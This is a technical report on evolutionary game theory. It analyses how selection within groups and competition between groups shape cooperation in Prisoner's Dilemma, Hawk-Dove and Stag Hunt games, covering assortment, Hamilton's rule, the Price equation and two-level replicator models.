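| Above 6 | Rises, peaks, then falls | T = 7, S = 0 | 1 + 5x − 3x² |
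| Above 4, up to 6 | Rises more and more slowly | T = 5, S = 0 | 1 + 3x − x² |
| 4 | Rises in a straight line | T = 4, S = 0 | 1 + 2x |
| From 2 to below 4 | Rises faster and faster | T = 3.5, S = 0 | 1 + 1.5x + 0.5x² |
| Below 2 | Falls first, then rises | T = 4, S = −4 | 1 − 2x + 4x² |

In the last case, a few cooperators lower the group's average payoff. Each time a lone cooperator meets a defector, it gets 5 less than it would by defecting, and its partner gets only 3 more. The average falls from 1 to 0.75 when a quarter of the group cooperates, and returns to 1 only when half cooperates. Groups made up entirely of cooperators still have the highest average, 3.

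The Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3.5 has the same G as the running example of the Prisoner's Delight, so groups earn the most in both games when everyone cooperates. But selection within the group removes the cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the defectors in the Prisoner's Delight.

In a Hawk-Dove game, S + T can be greater than, equal to or less than 2R. Changing T to 4 and S to 1.5 in the running example leaves x_eq at 1/3, but S + T is then 5.5, which is less than 2R, and x* rises from 5/6 to 1. Adding 1 to both R and T instead also leaves x_eq at 1/3 and raises x* to 1, with S + T equal to 2R.

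The group optimum in a Hawk-Dove game always has more cooperators than the interior equilibrium. If x* is below 1, the gap between them is

x* − x_eq = (T − S) / (2(S + T − R − P))

and T > S makes it positive. The reason is easiest to see at x_eq, where cooperators and defectors earn the same. A defector who switches to cooperation there loses practically nothing, but everyone who meets it earns more, because R > S and T > P. The individual has no reason to make a switch that would benefit the group.

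The sign of T − S also matters in the other two coexistence games, Leader and Hero. In both, T and S are greater than R, so S + T exceeds 2R and a mixed group always earns the most. The Leader game with T = 6 and S = 4 settles at 1/2 cooperators, while the group optimum is 2/3. Swapping T and S gives a Hero game with the same G and the same optimum, but the population now settles at 5/6. Because selection within the group now produces more cooperators than is best for the group, Cooney questioned whether "cooperation" is still the right word for that strategy.

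In the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Delight, T and S are both below R, so S + T is always less than 2R and x* = 1. The Prisoner's Delight also has S and T above P, so every additional cooperator raises the average. In a Stag Hunt the first few cooperators may lower it, as in the last type of Prisoner's Dilemma. With T = 2 and S = −1, the average dips to 0.92 at one sixth cooperators. At the interior equilibrium x_eq, however, the average is always above P and rising, so it keeps rising in any group that selection carries towards full cooperation.

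x* can be below 1 even when cooperation dominates. In the earlier game with T = 2 and S = 6, S + T is 8 and a group earns the most when three quarters of its members cooperate.

### Where the two levels agree

Selection within a group conflicts with selection between groups wherever it lowers the group's average payoff. The table shows where this happens, with the average payoff in brackets after each mix.

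| Class | Example | Within-group resting point | Group optimum | Share of cooperators at which the levels conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defection dominance | Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 5, S = 0 | 0 (1) | 1 (3) | Every mix |
| Defection dominance | Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 7, S = 0 | 0 (1) | 5/6 (3.08) | Below 5/6 |
| Defection dominance | Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 4, S = −4 | 0 (1) | 1 (3) | Above 1/4 |
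| Coexistence | Hawk-Dove, T = 5, S = 2 | 1/3 (2.33) | 5/6 (3.08) | 1/3 to 5/6 |
| Coexistence | Hawk-Dove, T = 4, S = 1.5 | 1/3 (2) | 1 (3) | Above 1/3 |
| Coexistence | Leader, T = 6, S = 4 | 1/2 (3.5) | 2/3 (3.67) | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Coexistence | Hero, T = 4, S = 6 | 5/6 (3.5) | 2/3 (3.67) | 2/3 to 5/6 |
| Bistability | Stag Hunt, T = 2, S = 0 | 0 (1) or 1 (3) | 1 (3) | Below 1/2 |
| Cooperation dominance | Prisoner's Delight, T = 2, S = 1.5 | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | None |
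| Cooperation dominance | T = 2, S = 6 | 1 (3) | 3/4 (3.25) | Above 3/4 |

In most games, selection within a group raises the group's average payoff at some mixes of members and lowers it at others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7, the average of a group that starts with 99 per cent cooperators rises from 3.01 to 3.08 as defectors spread, then falls to 1 as they spread past the optimum. In the running Hawk-Dove game, selection within the group raises the average of a group of defectors from 1 to 2.33, most of the way to the best possible average.

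### Average payoff as a measure of group success

Cooney's models assume that a group copies itself at a rate that increases with its average payoff, and that the copy replaces a randomly chosen group. The optimum x* is the same under any rule that makes a group's success always increase with its average payoff, for instance if groups with lower average payoffs are more likely to go extinct.

Total output ranks groups the same way as average payoff only if the groups are equally large. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, 400 defectors earn 400 in total and 100 cooperators earn 300, although each cooperator earns three times as much as each defector. If large groups win territory because of their numbers, the defectors have the advantage. The two measures are also hard to separate when payoffs determine growth, because a group with a high average soon becomes large.

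A survival threshold can make a bigger difference. Suppose a group's success depends only on whether it survives, and it survives only if its members' average payoff is at least 2. In the running Hawk-Dove game, any group with more than about 23 per cent cooperators survives. A group at its interior equilibrium, with an average of 2.33, is therefore as successful as one at the optimum, and competition between groups no longer favours additional cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same G, selection within the group eventually brings every group's average below 2.

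The average payoff can have a different shape when cooperation involves more than two individuals. In the earlier five-person game with a threshold of three, the average is 0.88 with three contributors and 0.80 with five, because the last two contributions reduce the contributors' payoffs without adding any benefit. Boza and Számadó simulated competition between groups playing such threshold games. When selection acted only between neighbouring groups, the average number of cooperators settled exactly at the threshold.

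Groups may also interact directly. In the model of Alexiou and Cooney, two groups meet in a contest, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. A group's chance of winning depends on its opponent's composition as well as its own. If a higher average payoff always improves the odds, x* is still the best composition. If the odds depend on something else, such as the number of members willing to fight, the best composition may be different.

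Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, point out that models of this kind have to specify what it means for a group to "fare better". In their model, groups play a Prisoner's Dilemma against neighbouring groups, and the results determine which groups split and which go extinct. A group's strategy is its members' average level of cooperation. Its payoff falls in proportion to that level and rises in proportion to its neighbours' levels. Whatever the neighbours do, a group earns more by cooperating less, so the best composition for any single group is one with no cooperation, even though groups would earn more if they all cooperated fully than if none did.

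## Groups that form anew each generation

Competition between groups can favour cooperators only if groups differ in their mix of members, and how long these differences persist depends on how long the groups do. Some groups form only briefly, and their members interact and then mix with the whole population before new groups form. Others last for many generations and produce daughter groups, for instance by splitting when they reach a maximum size.

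The choice between the two descriptions depends on how long a group lasts compared with the time selection needs to change it. If members leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, a group in the running Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, S = 0) that starts with 90 per cent cooperators has 84 per cent after one generation, 63 per cent after three and 5 per cent after seven. Groups that break up after a generation or two therefore still have most of their cooperators, while groups that stay together for fifty generations lose theirs long before the end unless groups with more cooperators replace them first.

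The choice also affects what a model counts. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, describe a standard distinction between two kinds of multilevel selection. In "multilevel selection I", groups are the surroundings in which individuals do well or badly, and the model tracks how common a trait is among individuals. In "multilevel selection II", the groups themselves reproduce, split or die out, and the model tracks how common each kind of group is. Of the 81 modelling studies they could classify fully, 36 used the first kind, 36 used the second and nine combined them. Some theorists doubt that these are two separate processes.

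### Trait groups and assortment

David Sloan Wilson introduced the best-known model of short-lived groups in 1975. Individuals from one large population settle into "trait groups", interact there, and then return to a common pool, from which the next groups form.

Suppose that a fraction x of the whole population cooperates and that the share of cooperators varies from group to group with variance V. Groups with many cooperators contain a large part of all cooperators, so the average cooperator lives in a group with a share of x + V/x. The average defector lives in a group with a share of x − V/(1 − x). The difference between the two is the assortment:

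r = V / (x(1 − x))

The ratio r, which population geneticists call F_ST, is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if every group contains only one type. In terms of encounters, an individual meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population with probability 1 − r.

Cooperators gained in the earlier pair of groups with 90 and 10 cooperators in every 100, where V is 0.16 and r is 0.64. They lost in the pair with 80 and 20, where V is 0.09 and r is 0.36. The gain in the first pair was temporary because the groups stayed together. If the groups' offspring instead pool and form new groups with r = 0.64 in every generation, the overall share of cooperators rises from 0.50 to 0.59, 0.66 and 0.73, and eventually to 1.

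Groups that form at random also differ by chance. With n members each, the variance between groups is x(1 − x)/n, so F_ST = 1/n. Part of this variance comes from each individual counting towards its own group's share, and it has to be left out because nobody plays against themselves. This gives r = (nF_ST − 1)/(n − 1), which is zero for random groups rather than 1/n. Random grouping for a single round therefore doesn't change the class of a two-person game. Assortment arises when like individuals come together more often than by chance, for example in families or among people who choose their partners.

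With assortment, the average payoffs become

π_C(x) = rR + (1 − r)(Rx + S(1 − x))

π_D(x) = rP + (1 − r)(Tx + P(1 − x))

The cooperator advantage is still linear in x, so its signs at the two ends still determine the class. The two numbers are now:

| Mix | Without assortment | With assortment |
|---|---|---|
| All defect (x = 0) | S − P | (S − P) + r(R − S) |
| All cooperate (x = 1) | R − T | (R − T) + r(T − P) |

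A rare cooperator among defectors now meets other cooperators in a share r of its encounters and earns R in those instead of S. A rare defector among cooperators meets other defectors in a share r of its encounters and earns P in those instead of T. In all four main games R > S and T > P, so these changes raise the rare cooperator's average payoff and lower the rare defector's. Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, writes the result as an ordinary game without assortment, in which S + r(R − S) replaces S and T − r(T − P) replaces T. He applies it to partner choice inside lasting groups, where it combines with group competition.

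### How assortment changes the class

The table shows how two Prisoner's Dilemmas with R = 3 and P = 1 change as assortment increases. Each pair of numbers gives the cooperator advantage at x = 0 and at x = 1.

| r | T = 5, S = 0 | Outcome | T = 3.5, S = −2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −2 | Defection takes over | −3, −0.5 | Defection takes over |
| 0.3 | −0.1, −0.8 | Defection takes over | −1.5, 0.25 | Cooperation takes over from above 86% |
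| 0.4 | 0.2, −0.4 | Coexistence at 33% | −1, 0.5 | Cooperation takes over from above 67% |
| 0.45 | 0.35, −0.2 | Coexistence at 64% | −0.75, 0.625 | Cooperation takes over from above 55% |
| 0.55 | 0.65, 0.2 | Cooperation takes over | −0.25, 0.875 | Cooperation takes over from above 22% |
| 0.7 | 1.1, 0.8 | Cooperation takes over | 0.5, 1.25 | Cooperation takes over |

The running Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a coexistence game at r = 1/3, and cooperation becomes dominant at r = 1/2. The game with T = 3.5 and S = −2 is bistable between r = 0.2 and r = 0.6 and is never a coexistence game.

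The map of T and S shows why. Increasing r moves a game in a straight line towards T = P, S = R (here T = 1, S = 3), which lies in the region of cooperation dominance. The four regions meet at T = 3, S = 1. A game passes that corner on the coexistence side if it starts with S + T above 4, and on the bistability side if it starts with S + T below 4. In general, the dividing line is S + T = R + P.

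The same rule follows from the payoff a player gives up by cooperating, which is P − S against a defector and T − R against a cooperator. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma these losses are 1 and 2. Cooperators lose less against defectors, so a moderate r is enough for them to spread while they are rare but not once they are common. With T = 3.5 and S = −2 the losses are 3 and 0.5, so a moderate r is enough for cooperators to persist once they are common but not to spread while they are rare. Cooney proves this for Prisoner's Dilemmas in general. His criterion is the sign of R + P − S − T, which also determines whether the group payoff G(x) curves upwards or downwards.

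*Hamilton's Rule in Non-Additive Games* (Tudge, Brede and colleagues, 2014) shows that assortment also raises the stable share of cooperators in a coexistence game and enlarges the basin of all-cooperation in a bistable one. With enough assortment, cooperation takes over from every starting mix in both games. In the running Hawk-Dove game, r = 0.25 raises the stable share from 33 to 56 per cent, and at r = 1/2 everyone cooperates. In the running Stag Hunt, r = 0.2 lowers the critical share from 50 to 25 per cent, and at r = 1/3 all-defection stops being stable.

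### Hamilton's rule

When S + T equals R + P, cooperating reduces one's own payoff by the same amount c whatever the partner does, and having a cooperative partner raises it by the same amount b whatever one does oneself. Both adjusted numbers are then rb − c, so they change sign together, and defection dominance turns directly into cooperation dominance at r = c/b. This is the rule William Hamilton published in 1964, that altruism spreads if rb > c, where r is the genetic relatedness between the helper and the recipient. With T = 4 and S = 0, c is 1, b is 3 and the threshold is 1/3.

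Tudge and colleagues call such games additive and note that they form only a single line on the map of T and S. To cover the other games, they let the cost and benefit depend on x, the fraction of cooperators. The cost, C(x) = (P − S)(1 − x) + (T − R)x, is how much less a cooperator earns on average than a defector when players meet at random. The benefit is B(x) = R − P + C(x). Cooperators increase if rB(x) > C(x). For the running Prisoner's Dilemma, this condition is r(3 + x) > 1 + x, which again gives thresholds of 1/3 at x = 0 and 1/2 at x = 1.

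### The Price equation and Simpson's paradox

Hamilton's rule has no term for groups, but for an additive game it can also be derived from competition between groups. The earlier split of evolutionary change into between-group and within-group parts comes from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Beheim and Bell (2024) apply this equation to additive games in the supplement to *Why Cultural Distance Can Promote — or Impede — Group-Beneficial Outcomes*.

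In such a game, a group's average payoff rises by b − c for each unit of p, its share of cooperators, so the between-group part is (b − c)V. Within a group, a cooperator earns c less than a defector, so the within-group part is −c times the average of p(1 − p). The variances within and between groups add up to x(1 − x). The two parts therefore sum to bV − cx(1 − x), or x(1 − x)(rb − c), and this sum is the average payoff times the change in x.

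In a numerical example with T = 4 and S = 0, two groups of 100 play once and leave offspring according to their payoffs.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors at the start | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 | 100 and 100 |
| Payoff of a cooperator | 2.4 | 0.6 | |
| Payoff of a defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | |
| Cooperators and defectors among the offspring | 192 and 68 | 12 and 128 | 204 and 196 |
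| Share of cooperators, before and after | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.20, 0.09 | 0.50, 0.51 |

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, since cooperators lose ground in both groups but gain slightly overall. They gain because r is 0.36, just above the threshold of 1/3. Selection between groups contributes 0.18 and selection within groups contributes −0.16, for a total of 0.02. Hamilton's rule gives the same total, 0.25 × (3 × 0.36 − 1) = 0.02. If the groups instead have 75 and 25 cooperators, r is 0.25 and the cooperators' overall share falls to 0.47.

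*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) applies the same accounting to cells that destroy themselves for the benefit of others. It found that these cooperators could not persist when the groups had nearly the same composition, but could when groups were so small that most contained only one type. The cooperators' gain between groups equalled their loss within groups at a mean group size of about 1.5 cells. If cells land in groups independently, about 43 per cent of the occupied groups at that mean size begin with a single cell.

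A positive between-group part does not prove that living in groups matters. Suppose cooperators leave three offspring and defectors one, whoever they live with. In the groups of 80 and 20, the average numbers of offspring are 2.6 and 1.4, as in the table, so the between-group part is again 0.18 even though the groups have no influence on anyone's success. Martins and Nomura argue more generally that one cannot identify the level at which selection acts from the equation's terms without also knowing what caused the differences in success.

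### Haystacks

A group may also last for a few generations and then dissolve. In 1964, Maynard Smith modelled mice that live in haystacks. A single fertilised female founds the colony in each haystack, and her descendants breed there until the haystacks disappear. All the mice then mix and mate before females found new colonies. He assumed that defectors always take over a mixed haystack before it disappears. According to Martins and Nomura, his analysis strengthened the view that group selection works only under restrictive conditions, such as small groups and low migration.

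A simplified version, in which two mice found each haystack and offspring are copies of a single parent, shows how the length of stay matters. The two founders meet at random. In each generation, every mouse plays the running Prisoner's Dilemma within its haystack and leaves as many offspring as its payoff. The numbers of descendants per founder when the haystack dissolves are themselves the payoffs of a game between founders:

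| Generations in the haystack | Cooperator with cooperator | Cooperator with defector | Defector with cooperator | Defector with defector | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defection dominance |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Bistability, threshold 20% |
| 3 | 27 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Bistability, threshold 4% |

A cooperator that shares its haystack with a defector leaves no offspring. The defector leaves five, but these meet only each other and so only replace themselves in later generations. Two cooperators that share a haystack triple their numbers every generation. After two generations the founders' game is a Stag Hunt, although the founders met at random and every round is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A longer stay in the haystack favours cooperation here because, from the second generation on, each mouse lives among descendants of very few founders.

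The result depends on unlimited growth. If food runs out and every haystack ends up with the same number of mice, two cooperators leave no more descendants than two defectors. Each member of a matched pair then gets a payoff of 1, while in a mixed pair the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0, so defection dominates.

### The island model

Limited space has a similar effect when groups never dissolve but exchange members. In Sewall Wright's island model, many groups of equal size n exchange migrants with the whole population. Offspring that stay in their home group grow up among relatives, which creates assortment. They also compete with those relatives for places.

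Taylor and Maciejewski (2012), in *An inclusive fitness analysis of synergistic interactions in structured populations*, calculate the combined effect when payoffs make only a small difference to reproduction. Each newborn stays in its group with probability h and takes the place of a random member. Otherwise it takes a place in a distant group. Cooperators increase if they would have the advantage in a well-mixed population with a fraction u of cooperators, where

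u = 1/2 + κ(x − 1/2) and κ = n(1 − h)/(n + 2h − nh)

If all newborns leave, κ is 1 and u equals x, so the ordinary two-sign test applies. As more newborns stay, κ falls towards 0 and u moves towards one half.

However many offspring stay in their home group, cooperation fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defectors have the advantage at every u. The benefit that a cooperator gives its neighbour does not appear in the condition for cooperation to succeed, because the neighbour's extra offspring take places in the same group, and the loss to the cooperator's relatives there exactly offsets the gain.

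In the running Hawk-Dove game, cooperators and defectors earn the same at u = 1/3. In groups of four where half the newborns stay, this corresponds to 25 per cent cooperators instead of 33, and cooperation disappears if 80 per cent or more stay. A Hawk-Dove game with T = 4 and S = 2.5 has its equilibrium above one half, at 60 per cent, and the same groups raise it to 65 per cent. The threshold of the running Stag Hunt is one half and doesn't move. Taylor and Maciejewski note that Hisashi Ohtsuki studied this example in 2010 for populations in which each generation completely replaces the last.

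Where competition happens matters as much as assortment. In trait groups, all offspring enter a common pool, so the extra offspring of a cooperative group displace members of other groups. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) vary the amount of mixing, m, between 0 and 1. For the running Prisoner's Dilemma, their condition for cooperation to be more common in the long run is r > (2.5 − m)/(2.5 + m). Relatedness, r, must therefore exceed 0.67 at m = 0.5 and 0.92 at m = 0.1. In their simulations, less mixing hindered cooperation even though it raised relatedness.

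### Are group selection and kin selection the same thing?

Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner have argued since 2007 that group selection and kin selection are mathematically equivalent, and that kin selection is easier to use. The additive game above supports the equivalence, since subtracting 0.16 from 0.18 and applying Hamilton's rule both give 0.02. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) describes the two as different ways of thinking about one process and concludes that the long debate was largely about nothing. Gardner's earlier paper, *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, adds that kin selection is not just group selection among families, because it can operate within a population of family groups even without selection between the groups. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016) reports that most biologists accept the equivalence, though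 dissent has grown. It bases the equivalence on the fact that both theories require cooperators to meet each other more often than they would by chance.

Matthijs van Veelen and three colleagues rejected the equivalence of group selection and inclusive fitness in 2012. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), van Veelen argues that not all group selection works through kinship, because people who share a norm may seek each other out without having inherited it from the same source. He treats separately the question of whether Hamilton's rule always predicts the direction of selection. He accepts that it does when the effect of cooperating doesn't depend on what others do, but argues that otherwise no meaningful definition of costs and benefits makes the rule work in every case.

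The Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout this report is such a case. A player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 and gives the defector 4, so with these values Hamilton's rule gives a threshold of r = 1/4. The rule therefore predicts that cooperators spread at r = 0.3, but defection dominates up to r = 1/3.

Defenders of Hamilton's rule usually define b and c as regression coefficients, the average effects that a partner's behaviour and one's own behaviour have on success in the current population. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, agrees that the rule cannot fail under that definition. At r = 0.4 and with 20 per cent cooperators, the regression gives c = 1.37 and b = 3.63, so rb is 1.45, which is more than c, and cooperators spread. With 50 per cent cooperators, it gives c = 1.5 and b = 3.5, so rb is 1.4, which is less than c, and they decline. Both predictions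 are right, since the stable equilibrium is at one third cooperators.

The difficulty is that the cost of cooperating appears to have risen although no payoff has changed. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, treats this as a sign that the statistical model is too simple. In one demonstration he generated artificial data in which a trait affected success only through its square. A regression without the square term estimated the linear effect at 0.984, when its true value was 0. He derives a whole family of rules that are all equally general and all get the direction right, and he recommends the one whose costs and benefits stay constant. For two-person games this is a rule that David Queller proposed in 1985, with an extra term for the synergy d = R + P − S − T:

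rb + (x + r(1 − x))d > c

With b = 4, c = 1 and d = −1, it reproduces the condition r(3 + x) > 1 + x. Van Veelen concludes that it is pointless to ask whether Hamilton's rule holds in nature, and that researchers should instead measure how success depends on both partners' behaviour.

Wild and West list Queller's extra term among several established ways to handle synergy. Their own method assumes that selection is weak and divides the synergy equally between the two partners. For two-person games, the two sides are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. Each exact condition gives the same direction of selection as the two adjusted signs. The two sides disagree about which numbers should be called costs and benefits.

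Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 modelling studies and found few extreme positions. Of the 68 that discussed equivalence, 12 accepted it without qualification, three rejected it, and 39 said it depended on the case. The other 14 accepted the mathematics but held that the two theories explained different things. Only one of the two reviewers classified the studies, so the exact numbers are less certain than the pattern.

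In larger groups, the disagreement is about more than words. In the earlier five-person game, three contributors are enough to give everyone 1, and contributing costs 0.2. Suppose that a rare cooperator has an average relatedness of 1/4 to the other four members. If all four are cooperators a quarter of the time and none are otherwise, it earns 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 on average, more than the 0 that defectors earn, and cooperation spreads. If exactly one of the four is always a cooperator, the group never reaches three contributors, the cooperator earns −0.2, and cooperation dies out. Average relatedness is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on how often each group composition occurs.

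## Groups that last and reproduce

When groups last for many generations, a model has to track how many groups have each mix of members as individuals reproduce within groups and the groups themselves reproduce.

### Births and deaths at two levels

Cooney starts with M groups of n members each. Every individual plays the game with all the other members of its group and gives birth at the rate

1 + w_I × (its average payoff)

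The offspring has the same strategy as its parent and replaces a randomly chosen member of the same group. The weight w_I measures how much payoff matters for individual reproduction.

Groups follow a rule of the same form. A group with average payoff G copies itself at the rate

Λ(1 + w_G × G)

and the copy, which has exactly the same mix of members, replaces a randomly chosen group. Λ (capital lambda) is the rate at which groups reproduce relative to individuals, and w_G measures how much payoff matters for the reproduction of groups. Every birth at either level causes one death at that level, so the number of groups and their size stay constant.

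In a group of ten with five cooperators, using the running Prisoner's Dilemma example (T = 5, S = 0) and w_I = 0.1, cooperators earn 1.33 on average and give birth at rate 1.13, while defectors earn 3.22 and give birth at rate 1.32. Half of all offspring replace someone of the other type, so the number of cooperators goes up by one about 2.8 times per unit of time and down by one about 3.3 times.

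*Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales* (Luo and Mattingly, 2017) represents such a process as balls in a row of urns. Each ball is a group, and the number on its urn is the number of cooperators in the group, from 0 to n. A birth inside a group moves its ball to a neighbouring urn or leaves it where it is. A group birth removes a ball from one urn and adds a ball to an urn that already holds one. Competition between groups can therefore make an existing mix more common but can't create a new one. Births inside groups can't move a ball out of either end urn, because a group of only cooperators or only defectors has no members of the other type to reproduce.

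### The two-level replicator equation

With very many groups, chance no longer affects the share of groups with each mix, because each event changes that share by only 1/M. Chance inside a group matters less as the group grows. Over one unit of time, the group of ten above loses 0.5 cooperators on average, with random variation of typically about 2.5 cooperators in either direction. In a group of a million with the same mix, the share of cooperators falls by 3.75 percentage points, with random variation of less than 0.1 points.

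Cooney first lets the number of groups grow without limit and then their size. A group's share of cooperators, x, can then take any value from 0 to 1, and a density f(x) describes the population. The area under f between x = 0.5 and x = 0.6, for instance, is the share of groups with 50 to 60 per cent cooperators. The density changes according to the two-level replicator equation:

∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x [x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D) f] + λ f (G(x) − ⟨G⟩)

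Here ⟨G⟩ is the average of G over all groups, and λ = Λw_G/w_I is the strength of group competition. Time is scaled so that each group on its own follows the ordinary replicator equation. At w_I = 0.1, one unit of time is about ten times as long as an individual takes to reproduce.

The first term describes selection within groups. A group at x moves along the line between 0 and 1 at speed x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D), so the flow of groups past x is this speed times f. The share of groups in any range rises if more groups flow in at one end than flow out at the other.

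The second term describes competition between groups. Groups whose average payoff is above ⟨G⟩ become more common, and those below it become rarer. The term has the same form as the ordinary replicator equation, with groups in place of strategies.

The two terms can be worked out for the running Prisoner's Dilemma when every mix is equally common at the start. The average payoff over all groups is then 2.17. With λ = 2, the share of groups in four of the ten ranges initially changes at the following rates, in percentage points per unit of time:

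| Cooperators in the group | Share at the start | Change from selection within groups | Change from group competition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 10% | +9.9 | −20.4 | −10.5 |
| 50 to 60% | 10% | +0.9 | +3.6 | +4.5 |
| 80 to 90% | 10% | −11.7 | +13.2 | +1.5 |
| 90 to 100% | 10% | −17.1 | +15.6 | −1.5 |

Selection within groups moves groups out of the top range, and no groups enter it from above, but group competition adds copies there at nearly the same rate as groups leave. In the bottom range, selection within groups steadily adds groups that have lost their cooperators, and group competition removes them twice as fast.

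If λ = 0, groups don't compete, and each moves to a stable equilibrium of the ordinary replicator equation. If selection acts only between groups, the density at x grows in proportion to e^(λG(x)t), and the population comes to consist of groups with the highest average payoff among those present at the start. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7 and S = 0, these groups would be five-sixths cooperators.

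### What λ measures

The strength of group competition, λ, increases if groups reproduce more often, if payoff matters more for groups, or if it matters less for individuals. Very different populations can have the same λ. For example, λ is 2 if groups reproduce a tenth as often as individuals and payoff matters 20 times as much for groups (Λ = 0.1, w_G = 0.2, w_I = 0.01), or if groups reproduce a thousandth as often and payoff matters 2,000 times as much.

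The old objection that individuals turn over much faster than groups concerns only Λ. It gives a strong but not conclusive reason to expect a small λ, because w_I may be small too. This would be so if defectors had only a slight reproductive advantage over the cooperators around them, while the average payoff strongly affected the group's survival. Luo and Mattingly likewise conclude that selection has visible effects at both levels only if the two forces are comparable, and that faster events can make up for weaker selection.

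The value λ = 1 has no special meaning, because the balance also depends on the payoffs. Multiplying all four payoffs by the same number scales both terms equally, so it leaves the balance unchanged.

### From fixed advantages to games

Shishi Luo introduced this kind of model in 2014 without a game. One of its motivations was infection. A fast-replicating virus strain displaces slower strains inside a host, but it may also make the host too ill to pass it on. In Luo's model, one type of individual reproduces at rate 1 + s and the other at rate 1, whatever the mix in the group. Groups reproduce at the rate w(1 + rx), where x is the share of the slower type. The slower type corresponds to cooperators and the faster one to defectors. For many large groups the model leads to the equation

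∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x) f] + λ f (x − ⟨x⟩)

where ⟨x⟩ is the average of x over all groups and λ = wr/s.

This equation has a simple solution in which the two levels balance. If λ = 2 and every mix is equally common at the start, the first term is 1 − 2x and the second is 2x − 1, so the density never changes. Every mixed group keeps losing slower individuals, but the proportion of groups with each mix stays the same because groups rich in the slower type copy themselves just fast enough to replace those that have declined.

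Luo and Mattingly proved that the process of births and deaths approaches this equation as the number and size of the groups grow, and worked out the equation's long-run behaviour. Alexiou and Cooney list later extensions, including calculations of the probability that one type takes over a finite population.

Cooney replaced Luo's fixed advantages with payoffs. Individuals reproduce according to π_C and π_D, and groups according to G, so the same four numbers determine selection at both levels. Unlike in Luo's model, the defectors' advantage can vary with the mix or change sign, as it does in the Hawk-Dove game, and a mixed group can have the highest average payoff.

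Luo's equation is the special case of Cooney's for additive games, which have a fixed cost c and benefit b. In these games, Cooney's first term is c times Luo's, and the second is (b − c) times Luo's. In the additive game with T = 4 and S = 0 (c = 1, b = 3), a group competition strength of 1 in Cooney's equation therefore corresponds to 2 in Luo's.

Before Cooney, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak had combined games with selection between groups in a model where groups split when they reach a maximum size. They calculated the probability that a single cooperator's descendants take over a population of defectors. This probability is less informative for games in which selection favours a mix of strategies, so Cooney follows the whole distribution of groups.

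### How rare nearly all-cooperator groups are at the start

The long-run outcome depends on how many groups start close to full cooperation, which the tail exponent θ measures. A starting distribution has exponent θ if, for small ε, the share of groups with a defector fraction below ε is approximately Cε^θ, where C is a constant. Groups with under 1 per cent defectors are a tenth as common as groups with under 10 per cent if θ = 1, and a hundredth as common if θ = 2.

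The bars below show three starting distributions. Each block stands for about 2 per cent of all groups.

```
Cooperators    θ = 1/2                  θ = 1        θ = 2

80 to 100%     ██████████████████████   ██████████   ██
60 to 80%      █████████                ██████████   ██████
40 to 60%      ███████                  ██████████   ██████████
20 to 40%      ██████                   ██████████   ██████████████
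0 to 20%       █████                    ██████████   ██████████████████
```

All three distributions have density θ(1 − x)^(θ−1), where x is the fraction of cooperators in a group. When θ = 1, every mix is equally common. As x approaches 1, the density rises without limit if θ is below 1 and falls to zero if θ is above 1. When θ = 2, one group in 10,000 has more than 99 per cent cooperators.

There are two extreme cases. If some groups consist entirely of cooperators, θ is 0. If no group has more than, say, 99 per cent cooperators, θ is infinite. For Luo's equation, Luo and Mattingly proved what happens in each case:

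| Groups at the start | θ | Long-run outcome in Luo's model |
|---|---|---|
| Some consist entirely of the slower type | 0 | The slower type takes over for any λ above 0 |
| Increasingly rare towards 100% of the slower type | Positive and finite | Both types survive if λ > θ, with an average share of 1 − θ/λ for the slower type; otherwise the faster type takes over |
| None close to 100% of the slower type | Infinite | The faster type takes over for any λ |

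In the first case, groups with no fast individuals never decline and always do better than average, so their share grows until no other groups are left. In the last case, every group declines, and copying cannot produce a group better than the best existing one. If the best groups start with 99 per cent of the slower type, they have less than half a per cent of it after 10 units of time, however strong the competition between groups is.

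The exponent θ describes only the extreme end of the distribution, so two populations that look alike can have different values. If every mix from 0 to 99 per cent cooperators is equally common and no group is above that, θ is infinite, although a five-bar histogram would look almost the same as for θ = 1. A finite number of groups always has an exponent of 0 if some groups contain only cooperators, and infinity if none do, because even the best group then falls short of 100 per cent. An intermediate θ therefore describes such a population only for a limited time. Among a million groups drawn from a uniform distribution, the best has about one member in a million of the faster type. In Luo's model, this group takes about 14 units of time to decline to an even mix.

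### Why the exponent never changes

In a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Hawk-Dove game, defectors increase in any group that is close to full cooperation, since they earn about T there and cooperators about R. If y is the small share of defectors, then

dy/dt ≈ (T − R)y

The share of defectors therefore grows by the same factor, e^((T−R)t), in all these groups. Groups that have fewer than a fraction ε of defectors at time t are the ones that had fewer than εe^(−(T−R)t) at the start. Their share at the start was about

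C(εe^(−(T−R)t))^θ = Cε^θ × e^(−θ(T−R)t)

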